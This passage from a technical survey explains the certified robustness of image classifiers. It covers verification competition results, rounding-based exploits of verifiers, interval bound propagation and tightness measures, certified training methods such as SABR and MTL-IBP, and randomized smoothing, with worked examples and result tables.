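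Kaulen and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of raising time limits to certify a few more inputs. Their evidence supports this for comparing training methods, although a shorter limit may lower certified accuracy and cannot raise it. Their networks were all trained with interval bounds, so the result may not hold for networks that are harder to verify. Someone who needs a guarantee for one particular input may still have good reason to allow more time.

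Comparisons between papers are less reliable. Mao and colleagues complain that researchers often copy results from earlier papers even though those papers used a different verifier and time limit. A new training method can then appear better only because its developers used a faster verifier.

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition that runs verifiers on the same problems with equal-cost hardware. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for an undecided instance and loses 150 points for a wrong result.

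In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first among thirteen tools. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple gives an idea of what branch and bound adds. It runs a PGD attack and then computes bounds much like those of α,β-CROWN, but never splits the problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below the winner's 1,182. Most of its deficit was in proofs, of which it found only 544. The comparison isn't exact, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the winner has many other refinements.

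The competition results also show how much verification of small networks has improved. One set of 186 instances uses the aircraft collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes each.

Image classifiers trained for verification remain harder to verify. One set contained 60 instances from six such networks, including the two networks in the table above. Its designer chose the instances to cover a range of difficulty, and α,β-CROWN had previously failed to decide 18 of them within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but proved no instances. The vision transformers in another set had only two or three layers and a clean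 accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10.

The winner's 94% is not a certified accuracy, because many instances don't involve images and designers often removed instances that were too easy. The CIFAR-100 set, for example, leaves out images that a basic bound can already certify. The totals also don't measure progress from year to year, because the problems change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets of problems in the main track, compared with 24 in 2026.

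### Errors in the verifier

It is hard to test whether a verifier is sound. The organizers of VNN-COMP usually don't know the right answer to an instance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample that works. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

A good record on ordinary problems is weak evidence that a verifier is sound, as the tool SobolBox shows. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer says that these verdicts are unsound. On the collision-avoidance networks, 115 of these verdicts earned full points, presumably because the properties did hold. On a set of image-generating networks, SobolBox received credit for nine such verdicts, although no other tool proved more than eight properties, and it was penalized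 for two wrong results.

The competition includes two sets designed to expose errors. One contains counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. The other contains networks built from logic puzzles with known solutions, using a construction like the one in the proof that verification is NP-hard. Across the main track, Ladner and colleagues count 955 incorrect or incomplete results for one tool, 94 for another and one for α,β-CROWN. These totals include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. The tool with 955 had a bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so its total is weak evidence that its proofs were false.

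### Rounding in the deployed program

Even if the verifier's code has no bugs, rounding can invalidate a proof that holds in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit this. They found inputs to an existing network that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims, and they built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

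Later verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the deployed network also rounds and its output may fall outside bounds that are correct for the exact network. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many inputs they process at once.

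Szász and colleagues built digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on such details. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit. They then tested eight well-known verifiers, including an earlier version of the method in α,β-CROWN, and all eight certified images that the network would misclassify on some other system.

These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the result matters most to someone verifying a model from an untrusted supplier. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the margin very little and is a danger mainly when the proved margin is close to zero. But no one can tell from a certificate whether the network is ordinary. Szász and colleagues offer no general solution, but they say bounds can be sound in practice if the deployed system always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order,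 precision and rounding exactly.

The competition's organizers had the same difficulty when checking counterexamples. Earlier rules accepted points that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. The 2026 rules required the altered input to satisfy the stated limits exactly. A tool still got its points if the network's output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, but the organizers didn't use that result to penalize tools that had reported a proof.

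### Which changes and which inputs the proof covers

Verifiers can often handle only very small perturbation sets. The transformer benchmarks in VNN-COMP use an L∞ budget of 1/255, so a proof doesn't cover changing even a single colour value by 2 on the 0–255 scale.

Verification can also cover input changes that norm balls don't describe well. One benchmark in the competition tests whether an indoor object classifier's prediction stays the same when the camera moves, though only by about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Another uses a second network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the proof covers only the images that this network can produce. Both are closer to changes that happen in practice, but neither covers everything a person would recognize as the same picture.

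The proofs also apply only to the inputs that the evaluator tested. A certified accuracy of 50% on 1,000 inputs means the verifier proved that the model classifies 500 of them correctly under every allowed perturbation. If the 1,000 inputs are a random sample, certified accuracy on new inputs from the same distribution is probably between 47% and 53%, but this range is a statistical estimate rather than a proof.

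Even this estimate can be too high if developers used the test set to choose their training settings. Kaulen and colleagues describe this as common practice in research on verifiable networks. When they used separate images to choose the settings, the best trade-offs on the test set were worse in every case. The individual proofs were still valid, but the earlier scores were too high as estimates of performance on new images.

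### Whether certification implies security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may improve the appearance of security more than security itself. Their central point is that a certificate bounds the distance from an input to the nearest change in the model's predicted class, not to the nearest error. Researchers know the correct labels of their test images, but the user of a deployed model doesn't know the correct label of a new input, and so can't tell whether its certificate belongs to a correct answer, an ordinary mistake or an image that someone has already altered.

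For example, an attacker might change a photograph of a cat by 20/255 so that the model answers "dog". If the model also answers "dog" everywhere within 8/255 of the altered photograph, a verifier can certify this wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and can avoid the guarantee by making a kind of change it doesn't cover. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead organizations to neglect other protections.

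They accept the reply that partial protection is still better than none, but think a false sense of security is likely to outweigh the benefit. They offer no measurements to support this prediction about how people will behave.

If an attacker has kept to the perturbation budget, a certificate for the input the model receives proves that the model gives the same answer as it would have given on the original. Suppose the attacker changes a photograph of a cat by no more than 8/255 and the model's answer changes from "cat" to "dog". The original photograph lies within 8/255 of the altered one, and the model answers "cat" there, so a sound verifier that checks the altered photograph at 8/255 can't certify "dog". A certificate doesn't reveal whether anyone altered the input.

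Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction stays constant against an attacker who keeps to the budget. They still object that nobody can make attackers do so, and that a constant answer may be wrong. Certified accuracy avoids the second problem because it counts only correct answers on labelled inputs. The objection applies when certificates are used on new inputs. In the running example, 1,000 unaltered inputs would yield 530 certificates, 30 of them for wrong answers.

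Cullen and colleagues think the only reliable information for a user is the absence of a certificate, which could serve as a warning. In the running example, this warning would apply to 470 of the 1,000 unaltered inputs, including 400 that the model answers correctly.

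## Interval bound propagation and measures of bound tightness

Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds every neuron layer by layer and takes about as much computation as running the network twice. In 2018, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, and a second group, Mirman and colleagues, developed it for neural networks and used it to train networks as well as verify them. The bounds are often much wider than necessary, and researchers measure the excess in several ways. These measures describe the quality of the proof, and a model can score well on them without being robust.

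### From the input to the margin

IBP starts from a box that gives each input value its own interval. For an L∞ budget this box is the perturbation set itself. Each interval has the original value as its centre and ε as its radius, which is half its width. Let c be the list of centres and r the list of radii. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds a list of constants b, which changes the box as follows:

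new centre = Wc + b

new radius = |W|r

Here |W| is W with all minus signs removed. A negative weight reverses the direction of a change but not its size, so every input adds to the radius. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, the centres of x₁ and x₂ are 4 and 1, and both radii are 0.1. The neuron's interval has centre 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 and radius 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so it runs from 5.5 to 6.5.

A ReLU clips both ends of the interval at zero:

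new lower bound = max(0, lower bound)

new upper bound = max(0, upper bound)

An interval from −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3, and one from −3 to −1 shrinks to the single value 0.

After the last layer, every logit has an interval. The simplest test compares the worst case for the right class with the best case for each rival:

lower bound on the margin against class j = (lower bound of f_y) − (upper bound of f_j)

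IBP certifies an input if the lower bound on the correct class's logit is greater than the upper bound on every wrong class's logit. For example, suppose a cat photograph has logits of 4.1 for "cat" and 3.6 for "dog". If both intervals have a radius of 0.2, "cat" gets at least 3.9 and "dog" at most 3.8, so "dog" can't win. With a radius of 0.7, the lower bound on the difference is 3.4 − 4.3 = −0.9, which leaves the input's robustness undecided. In exact arithmetic, IBP is sound because the box at each layer contains every value the layer can reach.

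Gowal and colleagues use a slightly better test. Because the margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer, they subtract one class's weights from the other's and then compute a single interval for the difference. Suppose the logit for "cat" is h + 1, the logit for "dog" is h, and the hidden unit h ranges from 0 to 5. Separate intervals give a lower bound of 1 − 5 = −4 on the margin. Subtracting first cancels h and gives the exact bound of 1.

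### A robust input that IBP cannot certify

This correction works only for the last layer. In the following small network, the loss happens one layer earlier. Two input values, both originally 0, can each move anywhere from −ε to ε. They feed two hidden units, and the hidden units determine the margin:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₁ − x₂

margin = h₁ − h₂ + 3

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives a margin of 3 + 2x₂. At a budget of 1, its smallest value is 1, so the model is robust. IBP gives h₁ and h₂ an interval from −2 to 2 each and computes a smallest margin of −2 − 2 + 3 = −1, which leaves the input undecided.

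For the margin to reach −1, h₁ would have to be −2 while h₂ is 2. These can't both hold, because h₁ = −2 requires x₁ = −1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₁ = 1. IBP can't rule this case out because it computes a separate interval for each hidden unit and doesn't track how both units depend on the same input. *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (Andrews, Kim and Mishra, 2026) calls this the dependency problem of interval arithmetic.

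At a budget of ε, the true smallest margin is 3 − 2ε and the IBP bound is 3 − 4ε. The model is therefore robust at every budget below 1.5, but IBP certifies it only below 0.75.

This network has no ReLUs, but adding them wouldn't necessarily help. If we added 10 to each hidden unit and put a ReLU after it, the ReLUs would pass every value through unchanged at budgets below 5. The two tens would cancel, so both bounds would be the same as before. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) give a similar example with ReLUs in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. In their network, the wrong class trails by at least 0.3 throughout the perturbation set, but the IBP bound allows it to lead by 0.6.

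### Linear bounds that keep track of the inputs

Linear relaxations recover some of the lost dependence. Instead of two numbers, they give each neuron two linear functions of the layer before it, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, is a widely used example. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, describe how it works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with the appropriate linear function until only the inputs remain. The budget enters at the end. In the small network this gives

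h₁ − h₂ + 3 = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 3 = 3 + 2x₂

and the smallest value at a budget of 1 is 1, which is exact.

ReLUs bring back some error. If the input z of a ReLU stays on one side of zero, the ReLU is linear and nothing is lost. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, CROWN uses a sloping line as the upper bound:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For the lower bound, it uses 0 when the negative part of the range is at least as long as the positive part, and z otherwise.

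To see the effect, add 1 to each hidden unit in the small network and put a ReLU after it. The margin becomes ReLU(h₁ + 1) − ReLU(h₂ + 1) + 3. At a budget of 1, the true minimum is still 1, and each ReLU has an input between −1 and 3. IBP gives both ReLU outputs an interval from 0 to 3, so its bound on the margin is 0 − 3 + 3 = 0, just short of a certificate. CROWN uses ReLU(h₁ + 1) ≥ h₁ + 1 and ReLU(h₂ + 1) ≤ ¾(h₂ + 2). Substituting these and then the inputs gives

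margin ≥ 2.5 + 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂

which is never below 0.5. CROWN certifies the input, although its bound is still only half the true minimum.

CROWN's bound is sometimes looser than IBP's. For ReLU(h₁ + 1) alone, CROWN's lower line reaches −1, while IBP gives the exact minimum of 0. Jovanović and colleagues say that only a few pairs of relaxations include one that is provably tighter than the other, and that the usual ranking of the rest comes from experiments.

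CROWN needs more computation than IBP because it repeats the backward substitution to bound the neurons in each layer. A hybrid, CROWN-IBP, reduces this computation by using IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN only for the output. Affine arithmetic, which Andrews and colleagues tried alongside intervals, also tracks dependence by writing every quantity as a weighted sum of shared noise terms, but it too needs more computation than intervals.

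### Measures of tightness

The simplest measure is box width, the upper bound minus the lower bound. In the small network without ReLUs, at a budget of 1, IBP bounds the margin between −1 and 7, a width of 8. Shi and colleagues used this measure in 2021 and called it "tightness". Like the margin, box width depends on the arbitrary scale of the logits, so multiplying every logit by ten would raise the width to 80.

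Mao, Müller and colleagues instead compare the IBP box with the best possible box. Their propagation tightness is

τ = (width of the smallest box containing the outputs) / (width of the IBP box)

The true margin ranges from 1 to 5, so τ is 4/8 = 0.5. A value of 1 means the IBP box is exact, and a value near 0 means it is far too wide. Multiplying the weights by ten scales both widths by the same factor, so τ stays the same.

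For a network of linear layers, the true width comes from multiplying the layers' weights together and then taking absolute values, whereas IBP takes absolute values in each layer before multiplying, so opposite effects cannot cancel. In the small network, x₁ affects the margin by +1 through h₁ and by −1 through h₂, so its total effect is 0, but IBP counts it as 2. The two effects of x₂ are both +1, so the total is 2 either way. The true radius is therefore 2ε and the IBP radius is 4ε.

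Exact bounds on the logits do not guarantee exact bounds on the margins, which exact certification requires. In the example with logits h + 1 and h, the interval for each logit can be exact while the margin computed from them is off by 5.

For ReLU networks, the smallest box takes too much computation to find, so Mao, Müller and colleagues define a local tightness. They fix each ReLU on or off, as it is for the unaltered input, and compute τ for the resulting linear network. This is exact for budgets too small to switch any ReLU. In the ReLU version of the small network, both ReLUs are on for the unaltered input, and the local tightness is 0.5. At a budget of 1, the ReLUs can switch. The true margin then runs from 1 to 5 and the IBP box from 0 to 6, so the actual τ is 0.67. The approximation was much closer on a small digit classifier, with an average error of at most 0.5% for budgets up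 to 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1.

Jovanović and colleagues compare verification methods on one fixed network by plotting the share of inputs each method certifies at every budget and measuring the area under the curve. On a normally trained digit classifier, the area is 0.73 for IBP and 3.36 for CROWN.

#### Certified radius over attacked radius

Another ratio divides the largest budget at which the verifier certifies an input by the smallest budget at which an attack on the same input succeeds. In the small network this is 0.75/1.5 = 0.5, the same as τ, because a single linear margin shrinks at a constant rate. The two can differ in networks with ReLUs. IBP certifies the ReLU version at budgets below 1, so the ratio is 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67, while the local τ is 0.5.

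This ratio can be computed without the exact box, but it mixes error from a loose bound with error from a weak attack. If a weak attack on the small network first succeeded at 2 instead of 1.5, the ratio would drop to 0.375 even though the bound hadn't changed.

In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) report the inverse ratio for a model that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. Their certificates come from averaging over random noise, not from IBP. On 82 images, the attacked radius was on average 3.41 times the certified one. They excluded another 18 images because the attack found no failure within its search limit. Those images probably have the largest ratios, so the average over all 100 would be higher. On two images the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, which they attribute to sampling error in the certificates.

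#### The gap to full verification

A measure on the scale of accuracy compares the share of inputs that IBP certifies with the share that a complete verifier certifies. Gowal and colleagues did this for networks that they had trained on IBP bounds, giving the complete verifier ten minutes per image. They report error rates, which convert to these accuracies:

| Images | Budget | Certified by IBP | Certified by the full verifier | Gap in points |
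|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% | 0.69 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% | 0.48 |

For most of these networks, IBP alone comes close to the full verifier. If neither the verifier nor a simpler fallback method reached a result in time, the image counted as not robust, so the true gaps could be slightly larger.

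The gap depends on the size of the margins as well as the tightness of the bounds. If the true smallest margin is 1 and the IBP bound is −1, the input adds to the gap. If the true value is 11 and the bound is 9, the bound is just as loose in absolute terms, but IBP certifies the input. A model with large margins can therefore have a small gap despite wide boxes.

### Training on interval bounds

IBP bounds are very loose on networks that weren't trained for them. Mao, Müller and colleagues calculated the tightness τ for linear networks with random weights. It is about 0.056 for a network with two layers and 500 hidden units, and it falls exponentially with depth. The scale of the random weights doesn't affect τ.

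Developers can tighten the bounds by including them in training. Gowal and colleagues build a set of worst-case logits by taking the lower bound for the right class and the upper bound for every other class. They then apply the usual cross-entropy loss to them. With a radius of 0.7 around the cat photograph's logits, "cat" gets 3.4 instead of 4.1, "dog" gets 4.3 instead of 3.6, and "frog" gets 1.0 instead of 0.3. The probability of "cat" drops from 61% to 28%, and the loss rises from 0.49 to 1.27. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a mixture of the two losses:

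total loss = κ × (loss on the original logits) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case logits)

They start with ordinary training (κ = 1 and a budget of 0), then gradually lower κ to 0.5 and raise the budget to its target. In their tests, raising the budget gradually was necessary.

On a small digit classifier, one pass through the training images took 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with a method that computes tighter bounds. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 32.04%, compared with a previous best of 21.78% for a single model.

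Training on these bounds changes the network in ways that reduce its clean accuracy. For two linear layers, Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that IBP is exact on every box only if, for each input and output, the input's effects on the output through the hidden units all have the same sign. In the small network, x₂ meets this condition but x₁ doesn't. If all the weights involved are nonzero, the condition restricts what the network can compute. With ten inputs and ten outputs, developers could freely choose the signs of only 19 of the 100 effects of an input on an output. Moving a network towards this condition tightens its bounds but leaves it with fewer ways to fit the data.

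### Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

It would seem better to train on tighter bounds such as CROWN's. Jovanović and colleagues found the opposite and call it the paradox of certified training. They trained the same digit classifier with five methods and certified each network at a budget of 0.3, using the method it was trained with:

| Method | Tightness (area under the curve) | Certified accuracy | Bound changes without jumps | Low sensitivity to the weights |
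|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

IBP produced the best network despite having the loosest bounds, which the evaluators also used to certify it. Across four image datasets, it came first in every test except the one with a fully connected network for pictures of clothing, where CROWN-IBP led 41.1% to 40.4%.

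The comparison with hBox shows that the problem lies in training. hBox treats a ReLU as IBP does if the ReLU can switch between active and inactive, and otherwise keeps the exact linear relation. It is provably tighter than IBP, so on any network it certifies every input that IBP certifies. The best possible network for hBox must therefore have at least as high a certified accuracy as the best one for IBP, but training with hBox didn't find it.

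Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter bounds. One is that the bounds can jump when a weight changes slightly. Suppose an input x ranges from −1 to 1 and a network outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is the weight being trained. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is always 1, and IBP gives exactly this value. CROWN also gives 1 when w is zero or negative. Just above zero, it switches to its other linear lower bound on the ReLU, and the bound on the output drops from 1 to almost 0. Training follows the slope of the loss, which does not show that such a drop is near.

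The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the first layer's weights. For IBP, this function is piecewise linear. For DeepZ and CROWN, it is a ratio of polynomials, because the slope of the upper line, u/(u − l), depends on the weights. In a network with three linear layers of 100 units and ReLUs between them, the degree of these polynomials can theoretically reach 60,000 in the worst case. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck. Plots of trained networks also show DeepZ's bound curving much more than IBP's.

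The table fits this explanation, since every method except IBP has at least one of the two faults. But five methods are too few to show how much each fault matters, which Jovanović and colleagues say probably varies with the network and the data. In a more direct test, they widened IBP's intervals by a fixed amount before each ReLU, which lowered certified accuracy on digits to 80.0%. They then replaced the fixed amount with one that was never larger but jumped as the bounds changed. With few jumps, accuracy was slightly better, at 81.8%, because the intervals were tighter on average, so a little discontinuity did no visible harm. With a thousand times as many jumps, accuracy fell to 57.0%, which shows that discontinuity can outweigh a gain in tightness.

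They also tried to repair the tighter methods, but removing one fault usually made another worse, and no modified method beat IBP. This result applies to training with a single kind of bound. Training with both CROWN-IBP's and IBP's bounds can often do better than training with IBP alone.

### How SABR and MTL-IBP use the bounds

Later methods keep IBP's bounds but reduce their influence. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma write in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that all the leading certified training methods now combine IBP with adversarial training. An attack gives a loss that is never higher than the true worst case, IBP gives one that is never lower, and the combined methods aim for a loss between the two.

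SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, applies IBP to only part of the perturbation set. It first runs a PGD attack to find a point where the model does badly, then propagates a small box placed near that point and inside the perturbation set. The box has radius λε, with λ chosen by the developer between 0 and 1. The method is ordinary IBP training at λ = 1 and adversarial training at λ = 0.

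MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues in 2024, computes both losses over the full budget and takes a weighted average:

loss = (1 − α) × (loss under a PGD attack) + α × (IBP loss)

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues write this weight as τ, but it has nothing to do with propagation tightness.

The small network without ReLUs shows the difference at a budget of 1. PGD finds the true worst margin of 1, and IBP gives −1. For SABR with λ = 0.4, the small box has x₂ between −1 and −0.2. The margin at its centre is 1.8 and the IBP radius is 1.6, so the bound is 0.2. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)):

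| Training method | Margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 1 | 0.31 |
| MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 | 1 and −1 | 0.41 |
| SABR with λ = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| IBP | −1 | 1.31 |

The true worst-case loss here is 0.31. IBP training would penalize this network heavily even though it is already robust, while SABR and MTL-IBP would penalize it less.

Neither SABR's loss nor MTL-IBP's is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A worse point may lie outside SABR's small box, and MTL-IBP's average can fall below the true worst case if the attack is weak. Developers therefore need a separate verifier to certify the finished network. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, both methods reduce IBP's influence further. SABR shrinks the output interval of every ReLU towards zero, and MTL-IBP gives the attack a larger perturbation budget than the one being certified.

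Melis and colleagues propose AD-CERT, which keeps the IBP loss but changes the adversarial part. It trains the network so that its probabilities for attacked images match those that a second, adversarially trained network gives for the unaltered images.

### What tightness says about robustness

A high τ means that IBP bounds a network's outputs tightly, whether or not the network is robust. This is clearest in a network with no negative weights, where raising an input never lowers an output. The smallest and largest outputs then occur at the corners of the input box that IBP uses, so IBP is exact and τ is 1.

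A two-class model with margin x₁ + x₂ + m and both inputs originally 0 has τ = 1 for every m, but an attacker succeeds once the budget reaches m/2. The model therefore fails at a budget of 0.05 when m = 0.1 and 5 when m = 10. The small network above has a τ of only 0.5 but is robust up to a budget of 1.5, thirty times the budget that breaks the model with m = 0.1.

Trained networks show the same separation. Mao, Müller and colleagues compared five training methods on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer network. COLT trains without IBP bounds, and IBP-R uses them only weakly. The accuracies for those two come from earlier papers, and the comparison gives no certified accuracy for PGD:

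| Training method | Budget | τ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
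| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At 2/255, τ is about 800 times as high with IBP training as with PGD training. A τ of 0.001 means that the IBP box is about a thousand times too wide. If a network with this τ were robust up to 2/255 on some image, IBP could certify it only up to roughly 0.002/255. IBP is therefore useless as a verifier for that network, but its failure to certify robustness is not evidence that an attack would succeed.

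Clean accuracy falls as τ rises at both budgets, which fits the idea that tight bounds restrict the network. At 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy, with a τ of 0.033, and IBP has the lowest. But at 8/255, the two methods with τ above 0.9 have the highest certified accuracy. The figures taken from other papers may reflect different verifiers and time limits, so small differences between rows mean little.

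An experiment with SABR avoids that problem by varying only λ, the size of the propagated box as a fraction of the budget ε. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, reducing λ from 1 raised both clean and certified accuracy until λ reached 0.4, where τ had fallen below 0.5. τ depended much more on the box size, λε, than on the budget. When Mao, Müller and colleagues trained a smaller network at many budgets, full IBP training gave lower certified accuracy than the looser methods up to about 1.3/255. From about 2.6/255, IBP's extra tightness made enough inputs certifiable to outweigh the lost accuracy.

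τ and accuracy also moved in opposite directions when Mao, Müller and colleagues widened a seven-layer network trained with IBP. As width increased, τ gradually fell and the share of training images that IBP certified rose. Extra width also improved certified accuracy on test images in all but one setting, although they say it did so in every setting. The exception was IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where doubling the width lowered certified accuracy from 34.17% to 33.98%.

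In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues extended the comparison to more methods for training verifiable networks. At the smaller budgets for digits and CIFAR-10, networks with lower τ always had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had τ close to 0. At the larger budgets, networks with similar τ could differ considerably in certified accuracy, and the best one didn't necessarily have the lowest τ.

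The pattern at small budgets covers only networks trained for certification. Adversarial training with PGD gives even lower values of τ, but the networks it produces are hard to certify, so a lower τ isn't always better.

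## Certified accuracy and average certified radius under randomized smoothing

Interval bounds and branch-and-bound work through a network neuron by neuron, which restricts them to fairly small networks. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's predictions. It adds random noise to an image many times, has the network classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common prediction. If the majority for that class is large enough, no small change to the image will change the result. This guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

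### How a majority becomes a radius

Let f be the original network, known as the base classifier. The noise on each colour value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class that f is most likely to return for x + noise

Let p be the probability that f returns this class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above one half, g gives the same answer at every point whose L2 distance from x is less than

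R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

The proof considers what an attacker gains by moving the image a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and if d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely. Among all base classifiers with the same p, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share for the winning class drops to

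Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹ and turns the value back into a probability. Every other base classifier keeps at least this share. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a move of 0.5 leaves at least 61% of the votes, and the share can't fall to one half until d reaches 0.64, which is R.

This argument does not depend on how the network works, so the base classifier can be of any size. The radius is also the largest provable from p alone, but a particular smoothed classifier may be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. For example, Cohen and colleagues construct one that gives the same answer everywhere, even though its certified radius at one input can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

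### Certifying one photograph

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues usually allow a failure probability α of 0.001. For a photograph of a cat and σ = 0.5, the steps might go as follows:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies and pick the most common answer, here "cat".
2. Draw n = 100,000 new copies and count the answers. Suppose 90,000 are "cat". The copies must be new because "cat" was chosen for doing well on the first 100.
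3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p. This is the value of p at which a count of 90,000 or more would have a probability of exactly α. Here it is about 0.897.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, return "cat" and the radius 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.897), which is about 0.63. Otherwise abstain.

This radius is slightly larger than the L2 limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10.

The radius depends on the sample size as well as the share of votes. If only 100 copies had been sampled and 90 of them classified as "cat", the lower bound would have been about 0.775 and the radius 0.38.

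The procedure also abstains whenever no class has a majority, even if one is well ahead of the rest. Suppose "cat" has a probability of 45%, "dog" has 20%, and the remainder is spread thinly over many classes. A more general formula uses the runner-up's probability as well:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p of the winner) − Φ⁻¹(p of the runner-up))

This gives a radius of 0.36σ, but the evaluator needs bounds for several classes that all hold at once. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) reports that two earlier papers divided the failure probability α among these bounds incorrectly. Dividing it equally among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet is valid, but it allows each bound a failure probability of only one in a million, which makes the bounds loose. The paper's method groups the unlikely classes so that fewer bounds share α.

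### Certified accuracy at a radius

A deterministic verifier usually checks one budget fixed in advance. Smoothing gives each input its own radius, so a single run yields certified accuracy at every radius r:

certified accuracy at r = (number of i for which the procedure returns yᵢ with a radius of at least r) / N

Wrong answers and abstentions both count as failures. Cohen and colleagues report these figures for CIFAR-10, with a separate network trained on noisy images for each σ:

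| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

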